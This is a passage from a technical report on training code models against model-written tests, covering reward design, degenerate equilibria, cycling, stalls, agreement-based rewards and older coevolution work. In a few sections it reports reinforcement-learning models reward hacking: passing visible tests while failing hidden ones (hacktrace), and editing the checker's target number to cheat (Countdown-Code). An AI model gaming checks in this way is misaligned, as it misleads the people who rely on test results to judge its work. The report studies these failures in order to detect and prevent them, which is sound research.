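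Still, the tester wrote these tests for one particular program, not as a complete suite. That program used the target correctly but could return the same triple twice, and changing the target would not have helped expose that bug. Given the program above, the tester might have detected the unused argument. One printed suite from each stage of training, for a single problem, isn't enough to tell.

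### Why a better tester would end it

Code-A1's tester gets a reward of 0.5 if it writes five correct tests with a target of 0 for the program that ignores its target (assuming the system hasn't stored any earlier failures for the problem). If the tester replaces one of them with a test whose correct output is the triples from [1, 2, -2, -1] that add up to 1, the program fails that test and the reward rises to 0.6. With five tests of that kind, the reward is 1. The tester can raise its reward by changing its tests, so this program and the five tests with a target of 0 aren't an equilibrium.

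The same argument works for any wrong program, because a wrong program mishandles at least one permitted input. An ideal tester, which can write any permitted input with its correct output, would get a higher reward by using that input. The coder would then get a higher reward by fixing the bug.

Real testers have a more limited range. If a tester only writes tests with a target of 0, the two models are in practice playing a smaller game, where it is an equilibrium for the coder to ignore the target and the tester to use 0. A frozen tester can't change its tests in response to the coder. UTRL freezes its tester whenever it trains the coder, and training a coder on a finished set of generated tests does the same for the whole run. Training then rewards a correct program no more than any other program that passes.

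A tester may also write the right test too rarely to learn from it. For each problem, Code-A1's tester writes eight suites against each of eight programs, then trains only on the group of eight suites whose rewards vary most. Suppose all eight programs ignore the target and one suite in 200 uses a different target. Then about 73% of the time, none of the 64 suites exposes the bug. When one does, its group's rewards vary more, so training is more likely to use that group. But mistakes in the expected outputs also make rewards vary, so training may use a group with those mistakes instead.

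### How many wrong programs get through

ATGEN's adversarial loop searches GPT-4o-mini's solutions for a wrong program that passes the tester's current test, so its success rate shows how easily a wrong program gets past a single test. Li and colleagues found such a program in 17.1% of cases with up to 10 attempts, 23.0% with up to 20 and 23.7% with up to 30. GPT-4o-mini sees only the problem statement and could not tailor its programs to the test, so these programs contain bugs that the test missed.

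If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 17.1% after 10 attempts would become about 31% after 20 and 43% after 30. Li and colleagues think the numbers level off because the tester improves, leaving fewer wrong programs that can pass. Differences between problems could also explain it. GPT-4o-mini may quickly write a wrong program that passes on some problems, while on others its programs may be either correct or caught by the test.

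The percentages may understate how easy it is to get past a test. The adaptive version of the loop searches only when the tester has beaten its old target, so if the percentages count all the training cases, the searches succeed more often than the percentages indicate. But a whole suite should be harder to get past than one test.

More tests from the same tester don't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues used 10 generated tests to choose among candidate programs, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 38.3% for human-written tests. Generating more than 10 tests brought no further gain. They suggest the gains stop because training rewards the tester for finding one effective test. If so, its later tests may mostly repeat the idea behind the first.

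UTRL's results give a rough estimate of how often wrong programs pass whole test suites. Lee and colleagues report that on their evaluation problems, the share of the coder's programs that the tester caught fell from 62.6% to 37.5% after the coder's first round of training, so the share that passed the tester's tests rose by about 25 percentage points. But according to the trusted tests, the trained coder solves only 15.3% of the problems, so correct programs can account for at most 15 of those 25 points. Wrong programs must account for the other 10 or more. And if about 85% of the programs are wrong and the tester catches 37.5%, more than half of the wrong ones pass its tests.

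These figures come from separate evaluations, so the estimate is approximate. It also doesn't show that the coder learned any tricks. A program that used to have three bugs and now has one rare bug is better, even if it still fails a trusted test. Some of the change is probably this kind of progress.

Missed bugs are also common in programs that models write for fixed tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models visible tests of function and security, then ran hidden tests on the programs that passed. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of them failed. One program for validating web addresses passed every visible check but mishandled deeply nested subdomains and encoded separators. In another experiment, a model could revise 55 programs after seeing their visible test results. All 55 had passed, so it changed none of them, but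 five failed the hidden tests.

### Coders trained on generated tests

Many wrong programs pass the generated tests, but in the published experiments, coders trained on those tests do about as well as coders trained on trusted tests, at least when the tester is good.

UTRL's coder scores only 0.6 points below the same model trained on trusted tests. That gap is about six of the 945 problems and could easily be chance. Training on tests written by GPT-4o works less well, and accuracy levels off below 12%. Either overfitting to a limited set of tests or wrong expected outputs could cause that plateau, and the result doesn't show which.

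Wang and colleagues tested the effect of freezing more directly. They had testers at different stages of training write tests, then used those as a fixed set to train a new 1.5B coder. The table gives average scores over three benchmarks, with the untrained coder and the full Code-A1 system for comparison:

| Tests used to train the coder | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained coder) | 51.21 |
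| Untrained tester's, frozen | 55.40 |
| Frozen, from a tester fine-tuned on human-written tests | 56.22 |
| Human-written | 56.23 |
| Code-A1 tester's, frozen | 56.75 |
| Code-A1 tester's, still training | 56.95 |

The coder trained on the Code-A1 tester's frozen tests slightly outperforms the one trained on human-written tests, and comes within 0.2 points of the coder trained against a live tester. Overfitting should be worst with frozen tests, because the tester can't react to what the coder learns, so either this coder didn't overfit much or the benchmarks didn't detect it. The benchmarks may not be very sensitive here, since training on even the untrained tester's tests gave about three quarters of the improvement.

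CURE's experiments support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues used their trained 4B model to write tests for training a 14B model, and after 150 steps the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. However, all of these runs are fairly short. A coder finds shortcuts by chance, so it has more opportunities to find one in a longer run.

### When the coder can see the tests

Results are much worse in some experiments where models have access to tests while they write. *hacktrace* (2026) reports one set of ten reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their random seed. In seven of them, the final model passed the visible tests 90–100% of the time but the full set only 1.7% of the time. In two others, both pass rates fell to zero. In the remaining run, the model passed the visible tests 8.3% of the time and never passed the full set.

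Not every model learns to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't cheat when trained directly, but when Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned it on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, it later cheated on 96% of problems.

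These rates don't apply to the coders in UTRL and Code-A1, which can't edit their tests or read them in advance. The rates do show how large the gap between results on visible and hidden tests can get. The result with the 1.2% of examples is also a reason to check the data used to prepare a coder, since reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that was rare at the start.

### Scoring the coder only on trusted tests

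CURE's coder can't overfit to the tester, because its reward is the number of trusted tests its program passes. This design requires trusted tests for every problem. The coder also loses most of the benefit of having an opponent, because the tests that determine its reward don't get harder as the tester improves. The tester's progress can still affect the coder, but only because one model plays both roles.

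The coder can also overfit to the trusted tests, especially if there are only a few. In the problem about triples, just one of the eight human-written tests catches the program that ignores its target. A benchmark with three of those eight, chosen at random, would have a 62.5% chance of missing the bug. With five, the chance would still be 37.5%.

### Aiming tests at each program

A white-box tester can respond to a shortcut as soon as it appears in a program. It can see the comparison with 0, so it doesn't have to guess that some coder might ignore the target. When Wang and colleagues hid the programs from their 1.5B tester, the coder's score fell most on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions, from 72.69 to 68.66. Its scores on the other two benchmarks fell by 0.34 and 1.48 points.

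The drop on HumanEval+ is large for a change to the tester's prompt, but some of it may be chance. Removing other parts of the system also lowered that score by two or three points. The single model that plays both roles scored 70.64, even though its tests are also black-box. Several runs of each version would make the comparison more convincing.

Targeted tests take a lot of resources. Code-A1's tester writes 64 suites per problem, while the black-box single model writes eight and runs every program on all of them. Code-A1 also needs a second model, to prevent self-collusion, and a reference solution for every problem.

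Targeting also makes the coder's rewards less comparable. The tester writes separate tests for each program, so two identical copies of program B can get different rewards if the tester finds the bug in one and misses it in the other. GRPO then treats the copy with the higher reward as better. Averaging over eight suites reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

### Building tests against many programs

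Tests written against a single coder tend to cover that coder's mistakes. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of programs instead. For each problem, eight open models write eight programs each, and a language model adds new tests over three rounds.

The tester writes tests in two ways. In the first, it is given the two programs that pass the most tests and three that disagree with one another as much as possible, and it looks for cases that the existing tests miss. In the second, it is given five programs that the existing tests can barely tell apart, and at least one of them must pass each new test and at least one must fail it. Tests written the second way survived the later filtering more often.

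Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the tests from each round. Before training, it averaged 44.8 over their coding benchmarks.

| Round | Problems | Tests per problem | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,803 | 10.8 | 46.6 |
| 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

The scores rise with every round. On the full version of BigCodeBench, training on the first set of tests lowered the score slightly, from 42.0 to 41.2, while training on the last set raised it to 43.4. Better tests probably caused much of this rise, but the last set also has 15% more problems than the first, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

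The tests became harder to pass, with the share of the pool's programs that passed everything falling from 43.8% to 31.2%. However, wrong tests would also lower this share, and the filtering relies on the pool's results instead of a reference solution. It removes any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. In the largest-number example, this removes t4, which every program fails, but keeps t3, which half of them pass. The filtering would also remove a correct test for a bug that nearly all the models share, which a coder of the same kind is likely to have too. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the tests are correct.

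The final set required about 1.4 million programs, each of which had to run on a growing number of tests. A coder trained on the finished set faces more varied tests than a single tester would usually write, but the set is fixed, so no one adds new tests if the coder finds a way around the existing ones.

### Holding back trusted tests as an alarm

Researchers can also keep some trusted tests out of training and use them only to check the coder. If its pass rate on generated tests keeps rising while its pass rate on the held-back tests stalls, it is probably overfitting.

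*SpecBench* (2026) applies this idea to larger programming projects. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. Each task has a visible test suite and a hidden one that tests the same features in realistic combinations. The difference between the two pass rates, which the paper calls the reward hacking gap, grows with the complexity of the task. However, the gap doesn't measure only reward hacking, because an honest programmer would also find it harder to get features to work together than to get each one to work, and so would show a gap as well.

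A second set of ten runs in *hacktrace*, with a different training setting, shows how hard it can be to set a threshold. The paper classes seven of them as honest, yet their pass rates were 8 to 25 points higher on the visible tests than on the full set. The two runs it classes as hacking had gaps of 33 and 85 points. The 85-point gap is unmistakable, but 33 is close to 25. In adversarial training, the tests also change, so the gap can grow just because the tester has started writing easier ones. Running a few saved programs from earlier in training on the new tests would help detect this.

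The alarm requires a fair number of trusted tests, which then can't be used to train the coder. With 200 held-back problems and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a small amount of overfitting would go undetected. The tests also become less reliable if researchers keep using them to decide which version of the model to keep, because this selection favours programs that happen to pass them.

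If there are no trusted tests to spare, it is sometimes possible to change a generated test and predict the new answer. One test for the problem about triples has the input [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], a target of 0 and the answer -2, 1, 1. Adding 1 to every number and 3 to the target gives [-1, 2, 2, 2, 2], a target of 3 and the answer -1, 2, 2. The program that ignores its target returns an empty list and fails. The program that stops after one triple still passes. Catching it would take a different change, such as adding numbers that form a second triple.

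## Forgetting, cycling and stalled training

A test with the wrong expected output or a shortcut harms training within one round. Cycles and stalls only become visible when someone compares rounds. In a cycle, the coder fixes the bug that the tester is targeting but brings back one it had fixed before, and the tester returns to its old attack. In a stall, one model gets so far ahead that every answer in a group earns the same reward, so training stops although the code is still wrong. Researchers who evolve programs by simulated natural selection ran into both problems long before anyone trained language models this way.

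### Two wrong programs, round by round

Take program B, which fails when every number is negative, and program C, which returns the first number in the list. Suppose the coder writes only these two. Test t5 has input [-2, -5] and expected output -2, so C passes it and B fails. Test t6 has input [1, 5] and expected output 5, so B passes it and C fails. If the tester earns reward for failures, training can go like this:

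| Round | The coder mostly writes | The tester learns to write | The coder then moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | t5 | C |
| 2 | C | t6 | B |
| 3 | B | t5 again | C |

Each model's reward goes up every time it trains, and after three rounds the coder still hasn't written a correct program.

The cycle depends on the coder not writing program A. A passes both tests, so it gains in every round in which the coder writes it, while B and C keep losing what they gained. Cycling should therefore be less of a danger for code than for a game like rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to some other move. A correct program never loses as long as the tests are correct, so the problems at risk are those the coder can't yet solve.

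Training can also stall with the same two programs. Suppose the coder starts with equal numbers of B and C, and the tester writes t6. The coder reasonably shifts towards B, which is right on far more lists than C. The tester then shifts towards lists of negative numbers and settles on t2, [-5, -2], because both B and the remaining copies of C fail it. Every program now scores 0, so the coder has nothing to learn from. Once the tester writes only t2, its rewards are all equal too.

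Training can also stall when the tester is behind the coder. If the coder writes only B and every test contains a positive number, all programs pass and no test earns a discrimination reward.

Equal rewards within a group are sometimes useful. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues give a reward of 0 to samples whose sandbox still doesn't respond after several retries. If this happens to the whole group, every reward is equal, so the advantages are zero and the outage can't cause a random update to the model.

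### Sorting networks and their parasites

The idea of evolving solutions against tests goes back at least to *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). Hillis was looking for short sorting networks, which sort a list by comparing fixed pairs of positions in a fixed order and swapping the items when they are the wrong way round. The shortest known network for 16 items used 60 comparisons.

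Hillis kept a population of 65,536 sorting networks on a grid. In each generation he scored them on a sample of test cases, discarded the worse half, and bred the rest with their neighbours. The best network this produced had 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a few decent solutions and stay there. The trivial-test problem also arose with this fixed source of tests. After the first few generations, almost every viable network sorted most of the test cases, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

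Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, scored by how many the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. Whenever a flawed type of network became common, parasites that exposed its flaw spread, and the networks had to change. He describes successive waves of epidemic and immunity. The best network now had 61 comparisons, and the runs kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations, whereas the earlier runs got stuck after a few hundred.

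Hillis had some advantages that people training a coder usually lack. The sorted order of any list is easy to compute, so a parasite couldn't gain by specifying a wrong output, and every input was valid. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts everything else, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-item network is correct. Hillis also used a whole population, so a good solution lost in one region of the grid might survive in another, but a single language model has no such backup.

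Arcuri and Yao (2007), in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, applied the idea to programs. They started from a formal specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. For the largest-number problem, it could require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. Programs earned reward for passing tests, and tests earned reward for making programs fail, essentially as in today's systems. *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development* (2014), a longer account, reports success on seven problems. The specification protects such a system from wrong expected outputs, but it doesn't by itself prevent cycling or stalling.

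### Progress that only the players can see

The cycle between B and C is an example of what *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) calls intransitive superiority, where one player beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. A population can then return to strategies it had abandoned, even though each step looked like an improvement. Because this is hard to detect in complicated applications, Watson and Pollack built three simple games with numbers where they could observe it directly. They also distinguish a player's performance against its current opponents from its performance by an outside measure. For a coder, these are its pass rates on the tester's tests and on trusted tests. In the table above, the pass rate on the tester's tests keeps recovering, but the share of correct programs stays at zero.

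In *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on competitive coevolution, Cartlidge (2004) identifies four ways it can fail. The system can settle in a "mediocre stable state", which is close to what this report calls a degenerate equilibrium. Populations can become too specialised, much like a coder that overfits to one tester. They can also cycle, or they can disengage, which happens when one side wins so consistently that the scores no longer distinguish good individuals from bad ones.

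Disengagement does more harm in evolution than a stall does under GRPO. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) point out in *Caring versus Sharing* that a nearly optimal population will probably get worse when selection stops, because mutation continues. GRPO has no mutation, and a group with equal rewards contributes no update. But the coder uses the same weights for every problem, so updates from other problems can still change how it handles a stalled one, and no reward corrects the change while the stall lasts.

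Cartlidge's remedy, reduced virulence, rewards parasites most for winning often rather than always. He reports that it prevented disengagement better than the only known alternatives, in both simple games and harder problems. A simple version for a tester would reward each test with $4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of programs that fail it. The reward is 0 if all the programs pass or all fail, and 1 if half fail.

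With equal numbers of B and C, t5 and t6 would each earn 1 and t2 would earn 0. The coder's rewards would then stay unequal, so training would no longer stall. But the reward favors t5 and t6, which can make the coder alternate between B and C, over t2, which would catch both. The method works much better once the coder sometimes writes A. With one A and seven copies of B in a group, t2 earns about 0.44. The formula would still need a reference check, because t3 can also split a group in half.

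### The Mistake Book

Wang and colleagues call Code-A1's store of past failures the Mistake Book, and they use it to stop the coder from forgetting old fixes. It works like this:

1. When a program fails a new test, the test enters the book with a count of 1.
2. When the problem comes up again, the system retrieves the stored tests with the highest counts and runs the coder's new programs on them, along with the tester's new tests.
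3. Each failure raises the count by one and each pass lowers it by one. At zero, the system deletes the test as mastered.

If the book has tests for a problem, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and the new ones. Suppose t5 is in the book and the tester has moved on to t6. B fails t5 and passes t6, so its reward is 0.5. C passes t5 and fails t6, so its reward is also 0.5. A passes both, so its reward is 1. Switching from C back to B no longer raises the reward, so the cycle stops, and the coder can only do better by writing a correct program.

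The book also makes the coder's rewards fairer. Each of the eight programs in a group gets different new tests but the same stored tests, so half of the reward is directly comparable across the group.

Wang and colleagues also describe the gap between the old and new pass rates as a signal for making tests gradually harder. But under GRPO, the book only halves the weight of new failures in the tester's reward.

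They trained their 1.5B models with and without the book:

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Correct tests | Mutation score | Mul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Mistake Book | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 27.05 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
| Without it | 69.66 | 63.94 | 33.73 | 25.50 | 27.41 | 6.99 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the book mainly prevents catastrophic forgetting in the coder, but the evidence is thin. Removing the book lowered the HumanEval+ score by about five of 164 problems and slightly raised the MBPP+ score. More importantly, none of these numbers measures forgetting. The book also gives the coder more tests and less noisy rewards, and either could improve its code even if the coder never forgot anything.

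Without the book, the tester's overall score, Mul, hardly changed, but both of its components did. The tests were correct less often and caught slightly more altered programs. The halved weight may explain this, because a full-strength reward for failures gives the tester less incentive to produce correct outputs. The differences are small and could also be due to chance.

After the book came into use, the coder's overall pass rate in training was at first lower than in the run without it, but its final benchmark average was higher. Someone choosing between the two runs by training reward could easily have picked the worse one.

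### Does deleting mastered tests let old bugs return?

In principle, the cycle can restart. Once the coder has switched from B to C, every C it writes lowers the count of t5. When t5 leaves the book, B again earns full reward against a tester that writes only t6.

The count can also reach zero too early. Suppose t5 has a count of 4, and six of the next eight programs pass it. The six passes and two failures together lower the count by four, so the system deletes the test while a quarter of those programs still have the bug.

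Deleting mastered tests still has a benefit, because keeping them shrinks the penalty for failing any other test. If the book has five tests for a problem, failing one lowers the coder's reward by 0.1. If it also keeps 95 tests that every program passes, failing the same test lowers the reward by only 0.005, and noise from the new tests can easily hide the difference. A compromise would be to move mastered tests to an archive, run a few of them at random on each visit to the problem, and put any failed tests back in the book. This would take little compute. Running the final coder and a coder trained without the book on all the archived tests would also provide the missing direct measurement of how many old bugs had come back.

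The published runs were too short to settle the question. Code-A1 trains on 9,688 problems in batches of 256, so one pass takes about 38 steps, and training stops after three passes. The book is empty for every problem on the first pass, so it can help on at most two. A test deleted on the second pass could have helped only on the third. The three-round cycle in the table above would barely fit. Deletion could matter much more in a run ten times as long.

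A white-box tester also reduces the risk, since it has access to the code and can write t5 again when a new copy of B contains `best = 0`. A black-box tester would have to rediscover t5 from the coder's failures.

### Why UTRL's third round brought no gain

UTRL keeps no store of old tests and trains its two models in turn. In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the 4B tester for 50 steps, then the coder for 330, and then the tester for another 170. The discrimination reward, the share of the coder's programs that the tester's valid tests catch, rose by only about 0.02 during the tester's first round of training. Training the coder then cut it from 0.626 to 0.375, and training the tester again raised it to 0.447. A third round produced no notable improvement.

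The second turn did make the tests more useful. When Lee and colleagues used them to choose among 32 programs, accuracy rose for all four models that supplied the programs:

| Programs from | After the tester's first turn | After its second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 16.7% |

The Qwen3-4B row is also a check for forgetting, because that model was the tester's original opponent. After training against a stronger coder, the tester did no worse on Qwen3-4B's programs, which is mild evidence against cycling on the tester's side.

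It's less clear that the stronger coder caused the improvement. The learning rate was five times as high in the tester's second turn as in its first, so each update changed the model more. Training the tester at the higher rate against the original coder would separate the two effects.

The lack of progress in the third round has several possible explanations, but the results rule out a good equilibrium with few bugs left to find. About 85% of the retrained coder's programs were wrong, and even after its second turn the tester caught only about 45% of them. Better tests also exist, since the benchmark's trusted tests are still much better at selecting programs.

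Lee and colleagues think the tester had reached the limit of its ability, and they expect a larger model to keep improving for more rounds. This is plausible but untested, because they trained their 14B tester for only one round.

A stall would look much the same. An average reward of 0.447 could mean that suites for the same problem differ a lot, which gives the tester plenty to learn from. It could also mean that every suite catches all the programs on 45% of the problems and none on the rest. In that case the discrimination reward has no effect on the update, and only the validity reward still trains the tester. The first thing to report is therefore the share of groups in which all the discrimination rewards are equal.

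A further experiment could separate the three explanations. For each problem where wrong programs get through, it would add a suite of trusted tests to the tester's group and check whether that suite catches more of them than the tester's own suites do. If it rarely does, there is little left to find. If it often does, the next step would be to draw several hundred suites from the tester instead of the usual handful. If some of these also catch more, the tester can write better tests but samples them too rarely to learn from them, and larger groups should help. If none do, the tester has probably reached its limit and needs to be a stronger model. The evaluation problems already come with plenty of trusted tests, so the experiment would mainly require computing time.

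### Training against past opponents

A standard defence against forgetting in evolutionary computing is to keep a "hall of fame" of past opponents and make new individuals compete against them too. Cartlidge and Bullock note that this does little about disengagement.

The Mistake Book is the closest thing to a hall of fame in the code systems described so far, but it saves old tests rather than the testers that wrote them. A saved tester could write new tests of the same kind, and a coder would find it harder to pass them with a narrow fix. According to their papers, neither Code-A1 nor UTRL trains a model against saved copies of its opponent. In UTRL, the tester's second turn uses only programs from the retrained coder.

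UTRL could easily add past opponents, because its tester faces eight programs per problem and four of them could come from an earlier coder. Suppose the old coder wrote B and the new one writes C. Then t5 catches half of the programs, t6 catches the other half, and t2 catches them all. Training now favors t2, which it didn't when the tester faced B and C one at a time.

But if the coder never writes A, t2 gives all its programs a score of 0, and training stalls instead of cycling. Remembering old opponents improves the tests but doesn't show the coder how to pass them. Both systems have a correct reference solution for every problem. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on these solutions alone. It solved only 3.6% of the evaluation problems, compared with 15.3% for the coder trained against the tester. Using the reference only where every program in a group fails might work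 better, but they didn't try it.

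## Rewards that use no trusted solution

Most remedies so far depend on a reference solution or trusted tests. Many programming problems come with neither, so a reward that needed neither could make far more of them usable for training. But without a reference solution or trusted tests, a training system can only check untrusted programs and untrusted tests against each other.

### Why the pass matrix can't settle it

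Suppose four programs all fail one test. A reward that sees only the pass matrix can't tell which side is wrong:

1. The failures have at least two explanations. The test may be right and the programs wrong, as when four copies of program B fail t2, which expects −2 for [-5, -2]. Or the programs may be right and the test wrong, as when four copies of program A fail t4, which expects 7 for [1, 2].
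2. Both cases produce the same row in the matrix, with four failures.
3. A reward computed only from the matrix gives identical rows identical rewards, so the tester earns as much for t4 as for t2.
4. Training should encourage t2 and discourage t4. The reward therefore needs some information or assumption from outside the matrix.

Recording every output instead of just passes and failures doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the problem statement changes to "return the largest number, or 0 if none is positive". Now B is correct, A is wrong, and t2 is a wrong-output test. But the programs return exactly what they returned before, so the execution results can't show which statement applies. The statement affects the results only through how the models read it when they write programs and expected outputs. If they all misread it in the same way, running the code won't expose the mistake.

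### Counting agreement

The most common assumption is that correct programs behave alike, while wrong programs go wrong in different ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, use it to choose among generated programs. A model writes many programs and many tests for a problem, and the method groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. If a group $S$ has $|S_x|$ programs and passes $|S_y|$ tests, its score is

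$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|$$

The method then picks any program from the group with the highest score. Chen and colleagues assume that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance.

For example, the candidates could be two copies of A, one of B and one of C, the program that returns the first number. The tests are t1, t2 and t6, which expects 5 for [1, 5]. A passes all three tests and scores 2 × 3 = 6, B scores 1 × 2 = 2, and C scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the rule picks A.

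With one copy of A and three of B, A scores 1 × 3 = 3 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6. The rule now picks B, although every test is correct and only A passes them all. Counting passed tests alone would have picked A. If the tester makes the same mistake as B and adds a test whose expected output for [-5, -2] is 0, B's score rises to 9 and the count of passed tests is tied at three.

Group size can also help a correct program win when some of the tests are bad. In one problem from the paper, a function has to decide whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. The correct group would have lost on tests alone, but it won when the number of tests passed was multiplied by group size, scoring 13,298 to 6,780.

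Another problem asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order otherwise. The correct sum is the first number plus the last. Programs that added up the whole list ranked first, because the confusing wording led to the same mistake in many samples.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the rule raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. On 53 HumanEval problems, a weaker model wrote a correct program but the rule ranked another group first. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

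### When more votes make the answer worse

Majority voting on a test's expected output relies on the same assumption. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives the right output, and $q$ the probability of its most common wrong output. With enough independent samples, the vote almost always picks the right output if $p > q$ and a wrong one if $p < q$.

The right answer can win the vote even if the model is usually wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong outputs, each wrong output gets only 7%, so the right answer wins. But if it is right 40% of the time and makes one particular mistake 50% of the time, the mistake wins, and extra samples make that more certain.

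Problems with yes-or-no answers are especially risky because all wrong answers to a given input are the same. Wang and colleagues' CURE paper lists such problems, along with ambiguous problems and inaccurate tests, among the cases where counting passed tests can fail.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence of correctness when the methods make different mistakes. *DuET* (2026) predicts expected outputs in two ways, by running generated code and by having a language model execute pseudocode, and combines the results. The first method is prone to programming mistakes and the second to arithmetic mistakes, so they are less likely to produce the same wrong output. ConVerTest, the system in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), chooses tests by consistency across samples, separately improves the programs with verification prompts, and then keeps only the tests that the programs support.

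These methods help more with careless errors than with a misreading that affects every step. Liang and colleagues warn that agreement alone can preserve a shared misunderstanding. HardTestGen's requirement that 90% of human solutions agree is probably safer, because different people wrote the solutions.

### Training on agreement

Training models to agree is riskier than using agreement to choose among programs. Selection leaves the model's errors as varied as before, while training makes agreeing answers more common, including wrong ones. For example, if every program returns 0 and every test expects 0, agreement is perfect and training has settled in a degenerate equilibrium.

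Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, trained a model on agreement between its own programs and tests, without trusted tests or reference solutions. Their system, Sol-Ver, uses Llama 3.1 8B to write about 103,000 problems, with programs and tests for them. The model writes the test inputs first, then predicts each output several times and takes a majority vote.

If at least one program passes all the tests for a problem, the system treats both the program and the tests as correct. The model first trains on these examples, then on pairs that teach it to prefer the passing program to a failing one and the agreed output to other outputs it predicted for the same input.

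Lin and colleagues noticed that if every test expects `True`, a program that always returns `True` passes. They prevent this simplest failure by selecting tests with varied expected outputs. This doesn't prevent a shared bug like B's, because B returns many different values.

In the first round, only 45% of the examples had a program that passed all the tests. Lin and colleagues also tried accepting programs that passed only some of them. The last two columns show the accuracy of the model's programs on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, and on LiveCodeBench:

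| Share of tests a program had to pass | Training pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 38.60 | 18.23 |
| More than 0 | 25,525 | 36.00 | 22.41 |
| More than 50% | 20,457 | 37.00 | 25.75 |
| More than 75% | 13,158 | 40.80 | 26.18 |
| All | 12,525 | 40.80 | 25.97 |

The loosest rule doubled the training data but lowered the MBPP score below the untrained model's. Strict agreement worked better, though it probably favours easy problems, where programs and tests are more likely to agree.

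Three rounds of strict agreement produced no collapse:

| | MBPP, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 38.6% → 41.0% | 18.2% → 27.2% |
| Expected outputs that are correct | 42.7% → 51.8% | 20.1% → 41.5% |
| Wrong programs that pass the tests | 12.8% → 9.6% | 20.8% → 18.6% |

On LiveCodeBench, the accuracy of the expected outputs doubled, but the tests caught only slightly more of the wrong programs. The share they missed fell from 20.8% to 18.6%, a difference of eight or nine of the benchmark's 400 wrong programs. This fits the training method, which rewards agreement and gives no extra credit for exposing a bug.

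One of the paper's examples suggests why the outputs improved. The task is to convert seconds to whole minutes. For 3,781 seconds, the model's test expected 3 minutes in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, the right answer, in the third. A program gets this right with one division, while the model has to work out the test's expected output itself. Programs can therefore correct the tests' arithmetic, as long as the programs and tests are both based on a correct reading of the problem.

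Poor tests can also make selection worse. Before training, Lin and colleagues ranked several MBPP programs by the model's own tests, which lowered accuracy from 38.6% to 35.0%. Even with voting, only 31.4% of the test sets were fully correct.

### Rewarding medium difficulty

A solve-rate reward ignores agreement and looks at how often a model succeeds. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one model propose tasks and solve them. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward for proposing it is

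$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Tasks that the model always or never solves earn nothing, and among the rest, harder tasks earn more.

This can be applied to the largest-number problem by treating each test as a task and the share of programs that pass it as $\bar r$. With two copies each of A and B, t1 and t4 earn 0, because every program passes t1 and none passes t4. That improves on rewarding only failures or only correctness. But t2 and t3 both earn 0.5, although t3 penalises correct code. ACE's rule for labelling inputs, which depends on a mix of successes and failures, has the same weakness.

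The formula can also favour the bad test. Here are the rewards when one program dominates a group of eight:

| Programs | Reward for t2 | Reward for t3 |
|---|---|---|
| One A, seven B | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Seven A, one B | 0.125 | 0.875 |

When most programs are wrong, the good test earns more. Once most are right, t3 earns seven times as much as t2, because only the remaining buggy program passes it. A low pass rate can mean that a test is difficult or that it is wrong. The formula is based on the first interpretation, and an agreement rule would be based on the second. Cartlidge's reward for moderately successful parasites relies on neither, but under it t2 and t3 always earn the same amount.

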